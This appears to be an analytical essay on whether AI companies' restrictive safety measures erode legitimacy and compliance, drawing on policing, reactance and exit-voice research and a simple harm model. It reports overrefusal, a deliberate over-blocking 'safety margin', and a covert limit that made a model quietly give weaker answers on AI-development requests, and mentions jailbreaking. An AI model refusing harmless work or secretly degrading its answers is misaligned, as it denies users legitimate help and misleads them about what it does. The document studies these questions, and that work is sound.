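# Legitimacy costs of restrictive AI safety measures and their effect on compliance

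## What restrictive safety measures are, and how they could cost legitimacy

Restrictive safety measures are the refusals, filters, access checks and withdrawals that AI companies, and sometimes governments, impose on AI systems to reduce the harm people can do with them. These measures also stop many people who mean no harm. A measure has a legitimacy cost when it weakens people's belief that whoever imposed it is entitled to make such rules and ought to be obeyed. Someone who no longer accepts a restriction may work around it or move to a system with fewer safeguards. If enough people with dangerous aims did that, the measure could increase harm.

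Suppose that in July 2026 someone pastes the results of a blood test into Claude Fable 5 and asks what the numbers mean. Fable 5 is a model that the company Anthropic had released the month before. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched it with a filter that blocked almost all biology questions. So the system passes the question to a weaker Anthropic model, which answers it, and the user sees a notice of the switch and a label with the name of the model that wrote the reply. (An update that August cut biology-related switches by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, so the same question would probably go through now.)

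On its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, Anthropic says the sender can edit the message and retry, report the block with a feedback button, or switch back to Fable 5 manually, although the filter may trigger again while the original question is still in the conversation. Some people can verify who they are through programmes Anthropic now runs for life science professionals and for defensive cybersecurity work, but a patient asking about a blood test fits neither. The sender can also accept the weaker model's answer, give up, or take the question to another company's model or to an unfiltered model on their own computer.

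### Five kinds of measure

In a *refusal*, the model itself turns down all or part of a request in an ordinary reply. Developers train models to decline certain requests, and businesses that build products on a model can restrict it further. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how it wants its models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith give the example of an airline that tells its customer service bot not to discuss the weather. Passengers usually can't see that instruction, so they can't know whether the airline or Anthropic set the limit. Askell and Carlsmith want the model to say that it is declining, though not necessarily why, partly so that people can look for help elsewhere. They also write that unhelpfulness is "never trivially 'safe'", and they consider it overcautious to cite very unlikely harms, assume bad intent or lecture people who didn't ask for ethical advice.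 Anthropic concedes that its training does not always achieve these aims. *Overrefusal* is when a model refuses a harmless request or a filter blocks one.

A *safety classifier* is a separate, smaller AI system that scans requests and outputs and blocks the ones it rates as risky. Sometimes the system then hands the request to a less capable model, as it did with the blood test. Anthropic calls this a fallback. Some blocks have no fallback, such as those on attempts to extract a model's internal reasoning, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. A block can happen even if the user typed nothing objectionable, because the classifiers also check files, search results and stored memory.

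When a request is refused, software developers who build on these models receive a response labelled "refusal", usually with a category such as "cyber" or "bio" and a sentence of explanation, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. A weaker model answers instead only if the developer has arranged for one. Anthropic charges for some of these refusals, including biology ones, even when the model produced no output. The company says this disrupts large-scale attempts to get round the safeguards.

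Some overrefusal is deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the company blocks so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, and it acknowledged that users would find this frustrating. When a request is blocked, the user can't tell whether the refusal is a mistake or a policy. A company can apologise for a mistake and fix it, but to defend a safety margin it has to persuade the person it blocked to accept the refusal for the sake of stopping somebody else.

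A *hidden limitation* weakens a model's answer without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes one that was disclosed in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, the safety disclosure that a developer publishes with a model. Fable 5 would give weaker answers to people who asked for help with cutting-edge AI development. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic. About a day after the release, amid protests over the secrecy, the company said it would make these restrictions visible. The programmer Simon Willison welcomed the change on his blog, but he objected to the rule as well as to hiding it, and thought Anthropic should drop that category of refusal altogether.

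People who don't know about a restriction can't rephrase, complain or go elsewhere. A hidden restriction also doesn't reduce legitimacy until people discover it. The loss may then be large, because users have reason to wonder about every mediocre answer they ever got.

An *access check* sorts people instead of requests. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* describes a system that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 from signals such as the general topics of conversation, the hours of use and the age of the account. If it estimates that the user is under 18, OpenAI moves the account to a version with teen protections, even if the owner gave an adult date of birth at sign-up. An adult can undo this by submitting a live selfie or a government ID to Persona, an outside verification company.

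Checks on profession more often loosen restrictions for the people who pass, an arrangement known as trusted access. Under its Daybreak scheme for cybersecurity, OpenAI considers an applicant's identity and intended use, among other things, and approved users can switch on "reduced refusals". Users can also lose access because of monitoring. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a developer can temporarily lose access to a model over suspicious-looking traffic, and one person's behaviour can shut out an entire organisation if the developer has not given each user a separate identifier. Colleagues who did nothing wrong can appeal.

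*Withdrawal* removes a feature or a whole model. Companies sometimes choose to do this, and governments can force them to. On 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5, the US government put export controls on it and its sister model Mythos 5, which required Anthropic to block access by foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

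### Legitimacy, trust and satisfaction

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, treats legitimacy as a widespread belief, among the people subject to some power, that its holder exercises it rightfully. Because legitimacy depends on what those people believe, a company can't establish it by testing its own product. Abiri's main example is social media. The platforms gave people far more reach than they had before, but the public still fought over who had let a handful of firms set the rules for speech. He puts the guardrails on AI models in the same class because private companies write them, their effects are public, and no political community authorised them.

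Criminologists distinguish legitimacy from trust because people hold both attitudes toward the police. *Carving up concepts* (Jackson and Gau, 2015) defines trust as a positive expectation about how officials will behave, and legitimacy as the belief that an institution has properties that justify its power, together with a sense of duty to obey. *Trust in justice* (Bradford, Jackson and Hough, 2016) adds that trusting means being willing to be vulnerable. Satisfaction means only that people are content with what they got, and it has long seemed a poor guide to how they regard authority. According to *Beyond Procedural Justice* (2012), Tom Tyler found in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) that the fairness of the procedure mattered more than whether the encounter had gone the citizen's way. Much of the research on procedural justice, the perceived fairness of how authorities make and deliver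 decisions, builds on Tyler's book.

Users can dislike a safety measure and still accept the company's authority to impose it, or be content with the outcome and reject that authority. For example, suppose OpenAI has wrongly moved two adults' ChatGPT accounts to the teen version. One is annoyed and doubts that the selfie check will work, but thinks a company in OpenAI's position is right to look for minors. The other passes the check in two minutes, regains full access and expects no further trouble, but still thinks a chatbot company has no right to guess people's ages from when they use it. Using a customer satisfaction survey to measure legitimacy would give the wrong result for both users.

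People also use different standards to decide what is legitimate. *Legitimacy, trust and legal cynicism* (Jackson and Oliveira, 2021) separates those standards from the belief that something is legitimate. One person may reject a block because nobody explained it, and another because nobody elected Anthropic. Better explanations and appeals would help with the first objection but do little about the second. Abiri makes this point about Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's content decisions. He argues that such procedures can justify how a firm moderates speech, but not why that firm should hold the power.

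This vocabulary may not fit AI companies. Bradford and colleagues note that the police offer a service people can take or leave, but also run a system of regulation to which people must submit. An AI company mostly provides a service. A customer who dislikes its rules can cancel, so it sounds odd to speak of a duty to obey a chatbot provider. This objection is strong where several companies offer much the same thing. It is weaker where one model is well ahead of the rest, or where a government imposed the rule on everyone, because leaving then means going without. A provider also probably depends on willing acceptance more than a police force does, because it can close an account but has little else to threaten people with.

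### What counts as compliance

Users comply in the narrow sense when they keep to a provider's usage rules, for instance by not lying about their profession to get past a check. In a looser sense they comply by staying on systems that have safeguards, whichever company runs them. For developers, compliance means keeping safeguards in what they build. (Researchers who test AI models often use the word for a model's doing what the user asked, which is nearly the opposite.)

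Following a provider's rules and remaining its customer often don't go together. Someone who cancels a subscription and downloads an unfiltered model hasn't broken the provider's rules. Someone who jailbreaks Fable 5, using unusual prompts to get past its safeguards, is breaking the rules but remains a customer whose misuse Anthropic has a chance of noticing. It is also hard to tell from behaviour whether someone is following the rules. People who want to evade a filter reword their questions, but so do people following the advice on Anthropic's own help page, so a count of reworded prompts is weak evidence of defiance.

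Whether people stay with a company's model matters because they can switch to an *open-weight* model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The download does not include the company's access checks or the classifiers on its servers, and the developer has no control over what people do with their copies. It does include the trained tendency to refuse, but people can remove that too, which produces an *uncensored* model. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites analyses that found numerous open-weight models with disabled safeguards or extra training for harmful tasks. Modified image models had become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues estimated that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones, so a person who switched to one gave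 up some capability, but not a great deal.

### From a blocked request to added harm

For a restriction to backfire through lost legitimacy, five things have to happen in turn:

1. People experience the measure as unfair.
2. They believe less in the provider's right to impose it.
3. They change what they do, by breaking rules, leaving or stripping out safeguards.
4. They end up using a less safe system than before.
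5. Total harm rises, after subtracting whatever harm the measure prevented.

Public anger is evidence about the start of this chain and departures are evidence about the middle, but neither shows that anyone suffered more harm.

A hypothetical example shows how the number of people affected can shrink at each step. Suppose a filter blocks 1,000 people, 400 of them think it unfair, and 150 of those lose some respect for the provider's right to set rules. Thirty of them leave, 25 for a rival with comparable safeguards and five for an uncensored model. If those five want their blood tests explained, the main danger is bad medical advice. If one of them is seeking a pathogen, the harm that person might do could outweigh every other effect, but the filter's benefits would then also include stopping anyone with the same aim who gave up when blocked. A survey of the 400 would not show how many people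 left, where they went, or what they wanted.

Policing research suggests caution in assuming that people comply less because they think a restriction is unfair. Many studies find that people who think the police treat them fairly are also more inclined to obey the law. In *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, Nagin and Telep reviewed the newer studies and still found a lack of evidence that the connection is causal, so that a policy of fairer treatment would increase compliance. People who were already law-abiding may have more pleasant dealings with the police. Similarly, people who always wanted an uncensored AI model might tell a survey that ordinary models are unfair, even though the restrictions haven't changed what they do.

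Safety measures that rarely block users could still lower trust. Bradford and colleagues report that unfair encounters with the police lower trust a good deal, while fair ones raise it by much less. If AI users react the same way, a few unfair blocks could lower trust more than many good answers raise it. But AI users may react differently. The usual explanation for the police finding is that people expect the police to be fair and react strongly when they aren't, and people may expect less of a software company.

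Users can also change their behaviour without making any judgement about legitimacy. Anthropic advises against using Fable 5 for professional biology research. A drug designer who takes that advice and buys from a rival has left because of a restriction, but may think the restriction entirely proper. Counting that departure as lost legitimacy would be a mistake and would lead to the wrong remedy, because explaining the restriction better would not help someone who needs a tool that answers their questions.

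## Theory: why people resist or leave, and when their leaving adds harm

Psychologists and economists have long had explanations for why people defy or abandon an authority, and four of them are relevant to AI restrictions. Each suggests a different response for a company that has just blocked someone's question. The four explanations come from work on policing, student essays and railways, so applying them to AI is extrapolation.

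### Punishment or obligation

On the deterrence account, people obey a rule when the likely penalty outweighs what they would gain by breaking it. Tyler (1990) argued instead, in *Why People Obey the Law*, that people obey mostly because they think they should. Hamilton (1991), reviewing the book in *Understanding Legal Compliance*, sets out Tyler's argument in three steps. Whether people comply depends mainly on their own morals and on whether they see the law's demand as legitimate. Its legitimacy in their eyes depends heavily on whether the authorities follow fair procedures. Whether a procedure seems fair depends little on who wins and more on things like getting a chance to put one's case. Tyler concentrated on legitimacy because authorities can change it more easily than they can change people's morals.

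His evidence came from telephone interviews with 1,575 Chicago residents in 1984, 804 of whom were interviewed again a year later. Of those 804, only 291 had recently had dealings with the police or courts in which they had something at stake. Hamilton thought the analyses that followed people over time most needed replication.

Tyler has stayed sceptical of deterrence. He calls it costly and minimally effective in the lecture *Legitimacy and Criminal Justice*, and in *Obeying the Law in America* he says perceived risk of punishment explains about 5% of the variation in drug use. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer gives coercion a larger role. *Understanding the Force of Law* (Tyler, 2016) presents the dispute as one over how much obedience comes from threats and how much from social norms, moral values and felt obligation. With AI these motives are hard to tell apart. Most people who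 never ask a chatbot for a nerve agent recipe don't want one, so their good behaviour isn't evidence that they accept the provider's authority.

If the deterrence account is right, an AI company should get better at catching people who evade its filters and close more of their accounts. That would not deter someone running a downloaded model at home. If Tyler is right, the company could block just as many requests and still see fewer workarounds, provided it gave reasons, avoided insulting people and let them object.

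Researchers disagree about how much the chance to object is worth. John Thibaut and Laurens Walker, whose theory Tyler was arguing against, held that people care about procedures because they want to influence the decision. If they are right, a feedback button that never changes anything earns a company no goodwill. Tyler held that being able to object has some value even to people who don't get the decision they want.

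Laws and refusals also differ in how much they depend on compliance. A speed limit works only if drivers slow down, but an AI model's refusal withholds help whatever the user thinks of it. This difference is relevant to both accounts, because a refusal's legitimacy starts to matter when the user considers getting around it or switching to another model.

### Rules that are none of the authority's business

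Trinkner, Jackson and Tyler (2018) suggest in *Bounded Authority* that people care about which powers an authority uses, and when and where it uses them, as well as whether its procedures are fair. People also regard some parts of their lives as off limits. For example, someone who thinks the law has no right to dictate which drugs people take may see an arrest for cannabis possession as an unjust intrusion, even if the officer follows correct procedure. The paper warns that someone who read only the research on fair procedure might conclude that the police may do anything, so long as they do it politely and impartially. Thacher makes a related criticism in *The Limits of Procedural Justice*, that this research leaves out by design the question of when the police should use coercion at all.

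The boundaries here are the ones people believe in, which may differ from the legal ones, so a company does not answer the complaint by pointing to its terms of service.

Trinkner and colleagues tested the idea on a 2012 survey of 1,603 US adults. They combined three judgements about local police into an index of appropriate behaviour, in which respect for boundaries had the largest weight (.46, against .38 for fair decisions and .26 for respectful treatment). This is weaker support than it looks, because the survey wasn't designed to measure boundaries. The researchers used questions about whether officers obey the law, respect rights and arrest people for no good reason. None of these questions is about which areas of life the police should stay out of.

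The boundary questions also added only a little. The full index explained 55% of the variation in whether people thought the police shared their sense of right and wrong, compared with 50% for the index without those questions. All of this is correlational, and people's opinion of the police could instead shape how they judge officers' conduct. In *Examining the Links Between Procedural Justice, Bounded Authority, and Legitimacy*, people who already thought well of the police tended to see the officer in a staged traffic stop as both fair and within his bounds.

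Trinkner and colleagues cite research in which children accept an authority's rules about harming others more readily than its rules about their own welfare. If adults judge AI companies the same way, they will tolerate a refusal to help with a weapon but resent a refusal to discuss their own blood test, sex life or drug use, and more polite refusals won't reduce that resentment much.

### Reactance

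In 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed that people who lose a freedom, or see it threatened, become motivated to get it back. He called this motivation reactance. It arises only if they believed they had the freedom, so removing a feature should provoke more reactance than never launching it. Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Tread on Me*, review the research since then. People may do the forbidden thing, encourage others to do it, turn against whoever imposed the restriction, or want the thing more. Messages full of "must" and "should" provoke more reactance than messages with "perhaps" and "maybe".

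Sensenig and Brehm (1968), in *Attitude Change from an Implied Threat to Attitudinal Freedom*, showed that an order can push people away from an opinion they already hold. The participants were women studying at Duke University. Each expected to write an essay on a political question and thought another student would choose the side for both of them. The experimenters forged the other student's note and always chose the side the participant already favoured. In some notes they asked whether that was all right with her, and in others they wrote, "I've decided we will both agree with this."

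Women who got the polite note moved 1.4 points further towards their own side on a 31-point scale. Those who got the order and expected four more like it moved 4.2 points away from their own side. Those who got a one-off order moved only 0.3 points away on average, which was not reliably different from the polite group. So expecting more orders seems to have mattered more than the single order, which is a bad sign for any filter that blocks the same person every day.

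The participants resisted the bossy student but rated that student about as likeable and competent as the polite one. Resistance can apparently occur without a loss of legitimacy, which complicates using users' resistance to measure that loss. The experiment was small, though, with about 30 women in each group, and it covered only one political issue. Sensenig and Brehm also thought full reversals were unusual, because the person giving the message often seems expert or the audience doesn't care much about the issue. In those cases, reactance only weakens the message.

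People also seem to fight a restriction harder when they think they can win. In *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) told some people that a restriction, such as a lower speed limit in cities, was certain to take effect, and told others that it might not. The first group viewed the restriction more favourably than a comparison group did, and the second viewed it less favourably. Laurin's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Situations They’re Stuck With*, is that fighting something unavoidable is pointless, but "if there's a chance I can beat it", wanting the restricted thing more motivates people to fight.

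Users have good reason to think they can get around many AI safeguards or get them changed. A filter may block one wording of a question and allow the next, and Anthropic stopped hiding its limits on Fable 5 about a day after release.

*Response to restrictive policies* (Laurin, Kay and colleagues, 2013) found that people reacted favourably to restrictive policies when nobody drew their attention to the restriction. When a company explains a block, it draws attention to it, so the notice might make the procedure seem fairer but also provoke more reactance.

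### Leaving and complaining

These three accounts largely leave out where a dissatisfied person could go. The economist Albert Hirschman made that central in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When an organisation gets worse, its customers or members can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). Loyalty, an attachment to the organisation, keeps people there longer and makes them more likely to complain before they leave.

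Hirschman asked why the Nigerian railways stayed bad even though lorries competed with them. He concluded that the customers who cared most about quality had switched to lorries, so the railways lost the people who would have complained loudest, while the state covered the financial losses. Similarly, if the users who most mind an AI company's restriction leave first, complaints could die down and the company could wrongly conclude that everyone has got used to it.

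Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* models the theory as a game. Leaving causes losses, which an organisation's leaders can prevent by changing their policy. Taking part in decisions is also a burden, but it gives members a share of what everyone gains when they stay. Complaints should therefore count for more when people could plausibly leave. But people also complain when leaving is hard. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) reviews studies of social media which found that collective protest is more likely when a platform makes decisions alone, offers few ways to object and has become hard to leave.

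Anger and departures can therefore move in opposite directions. Brehm expected reactance to be strongest where nothing else would meet the same need, though researchers have barely tested this. Those are also the cases in which Hirschman's customers have no alternative to switch to. A restriction on an AI model that is far ahead of the rest may cause an uproar but hardly any cancellations, whereas users choosing among five equally good models may leave without complaining.

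### Does a polite explanation help?

Suppose a chatbot refuses to write a sex scene for an adult novelist and courteously explains why. On Tyler's account, the courtesy and the explanation should help her accept the refusal. On the bounded authority account, they won't help much if she thinks a software company has no right to restrict her fiction. Brehm would expect her reaction to depend on how the refusal is phrased and how often she expects to face it again. Hirschman would look mainly at whether another model will write the scene.

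These predictions conflict less than they seem to, because an explanation can both show that the company decided fairly and change someone's mind about whether the subject is private. A person asking about a virus may see the question as a matter of their own curiosity until they learn that the same answer could help someone else make a weapon. They can then see that the rule concerns harm to other people, where people are readier to accept authority. The novelist's request involves two fictional adults, so unless the company can name someone the scene would hurt, explaining the restriction is only a courtesy. Explanations should therefore work best for restrictions that protect third parties, and worst for those that protect users from themselves or the company from embarrassment. This is a guess that combines two theories, and it would be fairly easy to test.

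### When leaving adds harm

If people leave, the restriction may be counterproductive, depending on how much harm they do or suffer where they go. The simple algebra below illustrates this with invented numbers.

Let h₀ be the average harm per user before the measure, h₁ the average harm among those who stay afterwards, and hₐ the average harm on the alternative system. Let d be the share of users who leave because of the measure, whether out of resentment or because they need a tool that answers. Average harm afterwards is

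(1 − d)h₁ + d·hₐ

The measure breaks even when this equals h₀. If hₐ is larger than h₁, solving for d gives

d = (h₀ − h₁) / (hₐ − h₁)

The fraction is the harm the measure prevents for each person who stays, divided by the extra harm from each person who leaves when they could have stayed.

Suppose the measure cuts average harm from 10 to 2. If the alternative has a harm of 12, the break-even share is 8/10, so more than 80% of users would have to leave for the measure to do more harm than good. If the alternative has a harm of 42, the break-even share is 8/40, or 20%.

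| Share who leave | Harm per user if hₐ = 10 | if hₐ = 12 | if hₐ = 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4 | 10 |
| 50% | 6 | 7 | 22 |
| 80% | 8.4 | 10 | 34 |
| 100% | 10 | 12 | 42 |

With hₐ = 10, the alternative is as harmful as the original system was before the restriction, so even if everybody left, harm would only return to its original level. More generally, harm after the restriction is an average of h₁ and hₐ, so it can't exceed h₀ unless at least one of them does. To argue that a restriction backfired through displacement, one must therefore show that people moved to something less safe than the *unrestricted* system, not just less safe than the restricted one.

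hₐ also has to be an average across all the places people go. In the last section's hypothetical example, 30 people left, 25 for a rival with comparable safeguards and five for an uncensored model. If harm is 2 at the rival and 42 on the uncensored model, hₐ is about 8.7. That is below 10, so the measure can't backfire with this mix of destinations, however many people leave.

Reactance can do damage even if nobody leaves, because users who stay and jailbreak the model raise h₁. If this raised h₁ from 2 to 6, the break-even share would fall from 80% to 67% for the milder alternative and from 20% to 11% for the worse one.

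### Dropping the simplifying assumptions

The formula treats everyone as equally risky, but a small number of people probably account for most serious misuse. Suppose that 90 out of 100 users cause 2 units of harm each and the other 10 cause 82 each. The average is still 10 units, and the total is 1,000. The measure cuts the harm from anyone who stays by 80%, so the total drops to 200 if nobody leaves.

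If only the ten dangerous users leave, for a system on which they do 20% more harm than they did originally, they cause 984 units of harm and the 90 who stay cause 36, for a total of 1,020. The measure has then backfired even though only a tenth of users left. In the simple version, where the alternative was also 20% worse than the original, 80% of users had to leave before the measure backfired.

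The ten were already causing 820 units of harm before the measure. If they cause no more harm on the new system than they did on the old one, the total is 856, and the measure has still helped a little. The earlier rule therefore still holds, as long as one compares the same people before and after. Finding that users of uncensored models have alarming aims would not show that restrictions did any damage, because those users may have had the same aims when they were using ChatGPT.

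The alternative may also be less capable. If the ten can do only half as much harm with it as they could with the original system, the total is 446, and driving them away was well worth it. The measure backfires only if the new system makes them about 18% more harmful than the old one did. How likely that is depends on the kind of harm. Someone who needs the best available model to design a pathogen loses a lot by switching to a weaker one, while someone making abusive images loses little or nothing, since modified open-weight models were already the most common tools for that. The protection also fades as open-weight models improve, so a restriction that helps in its first year could have no benefit by its third.

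Harmless users may also leave and lose protections they weren't thinking about. Someone might give up on a chatbot because it keeps refusing to write violent fiction, and a year later be suicidal and talking to an uncensored model that never suggests a crisis line. Suppose 30 of the 90 ordinary users leave, their average harm rises from 2 to 5 because of risks like this, and the ten dangerous users stay. The total harm is then 338, which is much worse than 200 but far better than 1,000, because the measure was preventing so much harm.

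If the measure had cut harm by only 5% among those who stayed, the same departures would have brought the total to 1,043, so the measure would have increased harm overall. Displacement is therefore most dangerous when a restriction irritates many people and prevents little harm. A company might also miss it completely, since a count of blocked biology questions doesn't include suicides among former customers.

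Finally, a provider can't see what people do on somebody else's system. While dangerous users stay, it can investigate strange requests, close accounts and use what it learns to improve its filters, which may also prevent harm by other people. This stops when they move to a model on their own computers. In the version where the ten leave for a system no worse than the original, total harm was 856 units, so the measure would backfire if losing sight of each of them added more than 14.4 units. The actual amount depends on how the provider was using the information. A provider that never looked at its logs loses nothing, and one that identified someone from the request it refused may already have learned most of what it could.

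## Studies of fair procedure in policing, courts and social media

Researchers have tested Tyler's theory of fair procedure on police forces and courts for over thirty years, and more recently on social media companies. In their studies, compliance means obeying the law, cooperating with an officer or keeping to a platform's rules. The studies below don't measure whether people leave, and in some settings, such as a police checkpoint, people can't leave.

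### What people mean by a fair procedure

Whether people find a procedure fair seems to depend on four things. The first is *voice*, a chance to give their side and some sign that somebody considered it. The second is *neutrality*, which means that the authority applies the same rules to everyone and is open about how it reached its decision. The third is *respect*, and the fourth is *trustworthy motives*, which means that the authority seems to sincerely care about the people it deals with.

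Katsaros, Tyler and colleagues (2022), in *Procedural Justice and Self Governance on Twitter*, measured fairness by asking people whose tweets had broken the rules to agree or disagree with seven statements. Three were about voice, two were about whether the person had received and understood an explanation, one was about equal treatment, and one was "Twitter treated me with respect". None was about Twitter's motives.

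Surveys like this record people's impressions of fairness, and someone who hates a rule may well report that nobody explained it properly, even if someone did. Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022), in *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*, avoided this problem in three US cities by putting trained observers in patrol cars. The observers scored how officers treated people, without knowing which officers had taken a course in fair treatment.

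Legitimacy has to be measured with its own questions. MacQueen and Bradford (2015), in *Enhancing public trust and police legitimacy during road traffic encounters*, asked Scottish drivers whether they felt a duty towards the police and whether they thought the police shared their moral values. The Twitter analysis has no such measure, so it can't show whether unfair treatment leads to rule-breaking by reducing legitimacy.

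### Fairness and obedience go together

People who think the police act fairly also tend to see them as legitimate. Across 123 studies with about 201,000 participants, the average correlation was 0.41, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

Fewer studies have looked at obedience, but by early 2018 there were 64, with 95 separate samples and 196 correlations. Pooled together, they show that people who saw the authorities as fair were more likely to see them as legitimate, and that people who saw them as legitimate were more likely to obey the law. Perceived fairness was also linked to obedience independently of legitimacy, but that link was weak, and in studies that followed the same people over time it could have been due to chance.

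This pattern fits Tyler's theory that fairness works through legitimacy. It also suggests that courtesy achieves little if it doesn't change people's view of the authority. But results varied a lot between studies, and even following people over time doesn't establish causation. Trinkner (2019), in *Turning the corner on procedural justice theory*, discusses the warning that law-abiding people may simply view the police more favorably.

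Nagin and Telep also object that people form their opinions of the police over a lifetime, from history, culture, neighbours and family, so an encounter or two with an officer is only a small part of what shapes them. They complain that Tyler mistook this objection for a demand for randomised trials. They are most sceptical about crimes such as assault and theft, which nearly everyone thinks are wrong whatever they think of the police, so more courteous policing shouldn't prevent many of them. Tyler answered that experiments and other causal studies, many from outside policing, were enough evidence to go ahead with reforms. Nagin and Telep also want the police to treat people fairly, but for its own sake.

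### Trials with police officers

*Legitimacy in Policing* (Mazerolle, Bennett and colleagues, 2012) gathered evaluations of police-led schemes that aimed to raise legitimacy or used at least one of the four elements of fair procedure. The review found 163 studies, of which 30 met its standards. Those 30 contained 41 separate evaluations.

| Outcome | Evaluations | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
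| Satisfaction and confidence | 29 | 1.75 | 1.54 to 1.99 |
| Compliance and cooperation | 8 | 1.62 | 1.13 to 2.32 |
| Perceived procedural justice | 14 | 1.47 | 1.16 to 1.86 |
| Legitimacy | 7 | 1.58 | 0.85 to 2.95 |

An odds ratio above 1 favours the scheme. If half the public would have complied anyway, a ratio of 1.62 raises that to about 62%. The interval for legitimacy includes 1, so the schemes may not have changed it. The schemes seem to have improved how people responded to the police, but they showed no effect on reoffending in either police records or offenders' own reports. Mazerolle and colleagues also found a clear lack of randomised experiments that tested the elements of fair treatment separately.

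The trial that later researchers most wanted to copy took place at roadside breath tests in Queensland, Australia. An ordinary test took about 30 seconds, with hardly any conversation. In the trial, some officers followed a script in which they greeted the driver, explained the operation, invited questions, handed over a newsletter and thanked the driver for something like wearing a seat belt. Drivers who got the script were more satisfied, thought the police were fairer and said they were more willing to comply. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department guide to crime programmes, rates the approach "Promising" and reports that it also changed people's views on drinking and driving.

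The trial covered over 20,000 stops, but only 13% of drivers answered the survey. The response rate was lower among those who got the script, so drivers annoyed by the delay may have thrown the questionnaire away. A later analysis found that the results would hold even with moderate bias of this kind. Still, drivers' statements that they will comply are weaker evidence than records of what they did.

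When MacQueen and Bradford tried to repeat the trial in Scotland in the winter of 2013–14, it appeared to backfire. They paired up the country's 20 road policing units and randomly chose one unit in each pair for the experiment. Officers in the chosen units worked a list of key messages into every stop and gave drivers a leaflet explaining the road safety campaign. Drivers' ratings of the officers' fairness, and of the stop as a whole, improved over the period in the other units but not in the chosen ones. This is weak evidence of harm, because the difference was significant only at the 10% level and 816 of 12,431 questionnaires (6.6%) came back. However, the estimated effect was negative on all seven of the study's measures. The effects on legitimacy and on general trust in the police were too small to distinguish from chance.

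Scottish officers were already talking to drivers and putting them at ease, and on every question about the stop at least 80% of drivers gave a positive answer. The list of messages may have made a natural conversation sound scripted, or the extra talk may have held people up. MacQueen and Bradford couldn't tell, because they hadn't asked how long the stops took. In their slides on the project, *The Scottish Community Engagement Trial*, they also mention problems with police culture and with how fairly the force treated its own staff.

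Weisburd and colleagues came closer to testing every step from fair treatment to behaviour. They matched 28 officers in pairs and gave one officer in each pair 40 hours of training in procedural justice. The officers then patrolled 120 high-crime streets in Tucson, Cambridge (Massachusetts) and Houston for nine months. The trained officers covered half the streets and the others covered the rest.

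The trained officers gave people more chance to be heard, and observers gave them an average disrespect score of 0.04, against 0.25 for the comparison officers. They also made over 60% fewer arrests. Residents of their streets became less likely than residents of the comparison streets to say that the police harassed people or used too much force. Recorded crime incidents on their streets were 14% lower during the trial, relative to the comparison streets.

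But residents didn't see the police as more legitimate, either on their own street or in the city as a whole. If fairer policing reduced crime in these places, it apparently did so without increasing legitimacy, and Weisburd and colleagues conclude that their findings don't support the theory's account of how fairness works. Other officers still did roughly 40% to 50% of the policing on the same streets, which may have hidden a change. The reduction in crime is also uncertain, because calls from the public about crime didn't fall significantly, and in the six months after the trial the gap in recorded incidents was small enough to be due to chance.

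In an Australian experiment, some drink-drivers went to court as usual and others went to a restorative conference, a meeting about the offence that its advocates expected to feel fairer. Attending a conference instead of court had no direct effect on later offending.

Short experiments give more encouraging results. In *'I can see that it's bad for them'*, about 300 people judged a made-up scene in which the police treated somebody else fairly or unfairly. The police's average legitimacy score was 3.28 in the fair version and 2.80 in the unfair one. But nine months of real policing didn't change the opinions of the residents in Weisburd's study. An AI company that tests the wording of its refusals on survey volunteers could likewise find an effect that doesn't appear in real use.

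### Rule-breakers on Twitter, Facebook and Reddit

Katsaros and colleagues surveyed Twitter users who had recently broken the site's rules on hateful conduct, abuse or self-harm. Twitter had made these users delete the offending tweet before they could use the site again. It showed 186,405 of them an invitation, and 10,487 (5.6%) began the survey. In the next 90 days, 22% of the respondents broke a rule again.

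Users who thought the process was fair were slightly less likely to reoffend, after controlling for how often they had offended before. The standardised coefficient is −0.05 in the paper's text and −0.07 in its diagram of the same model, and the whole model explained 3% of the variation in reoffending. A yes-or-no outcome with a 22% rate has a standard deviation of √(0.22 × 0.78), or about 0.41, and 0.05 times 0.41 is about two percentage points. If the relationship is causal and roughly linear, users who felt one standard deviation more fairly treated would therefore reoffend about 20% of the time instead of 22%, or about 19% with the larger coefficient.

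If Twitter could raise everyone's sense of fairness by that much, it would have nearly 5,000 fewer repeat offenders among the 235,626 accounts that qualified for the study. A platform might well consider that worthwhile, but the large majority of those who would have reoffended would still do so.

In the study, the seven statements about procedure were more strongly linked to overall fairness (0.52) than agreement with Twitter's decision was (0.35). *The Procedural Justice Framework for Tech Professionals*, a guide from the Social Media Governance Initiative at Yale Law School, overstates this difference. It tells companies that agreement with the decision "was not significantly correlated to future violations". In the model, both agreement and the seven statements were linked to reoffending only through overall fairness, and agreement's link to fairness was about two-thirds as strong as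 that of procedure. An AI company that followed the guide might improve its explanations but neglect the number of harmless requests it blocks.

Much of the rule-breaking on Twitter wasn't defiance. About a third of respondents thought their tweet was appropriate, and only 1.6% said they wanted to harm someone. A quarter either thought Twitter had no rules about behaviour or weren't sure, although it had just enforced one on them. These users may need to learn the rules more than they need to respect Twitter. Users' values mattered about as much to reoffending as their treatment did. Those who cared most about safety reoffended less, and those who cared most about free speech reoffended slightly more.

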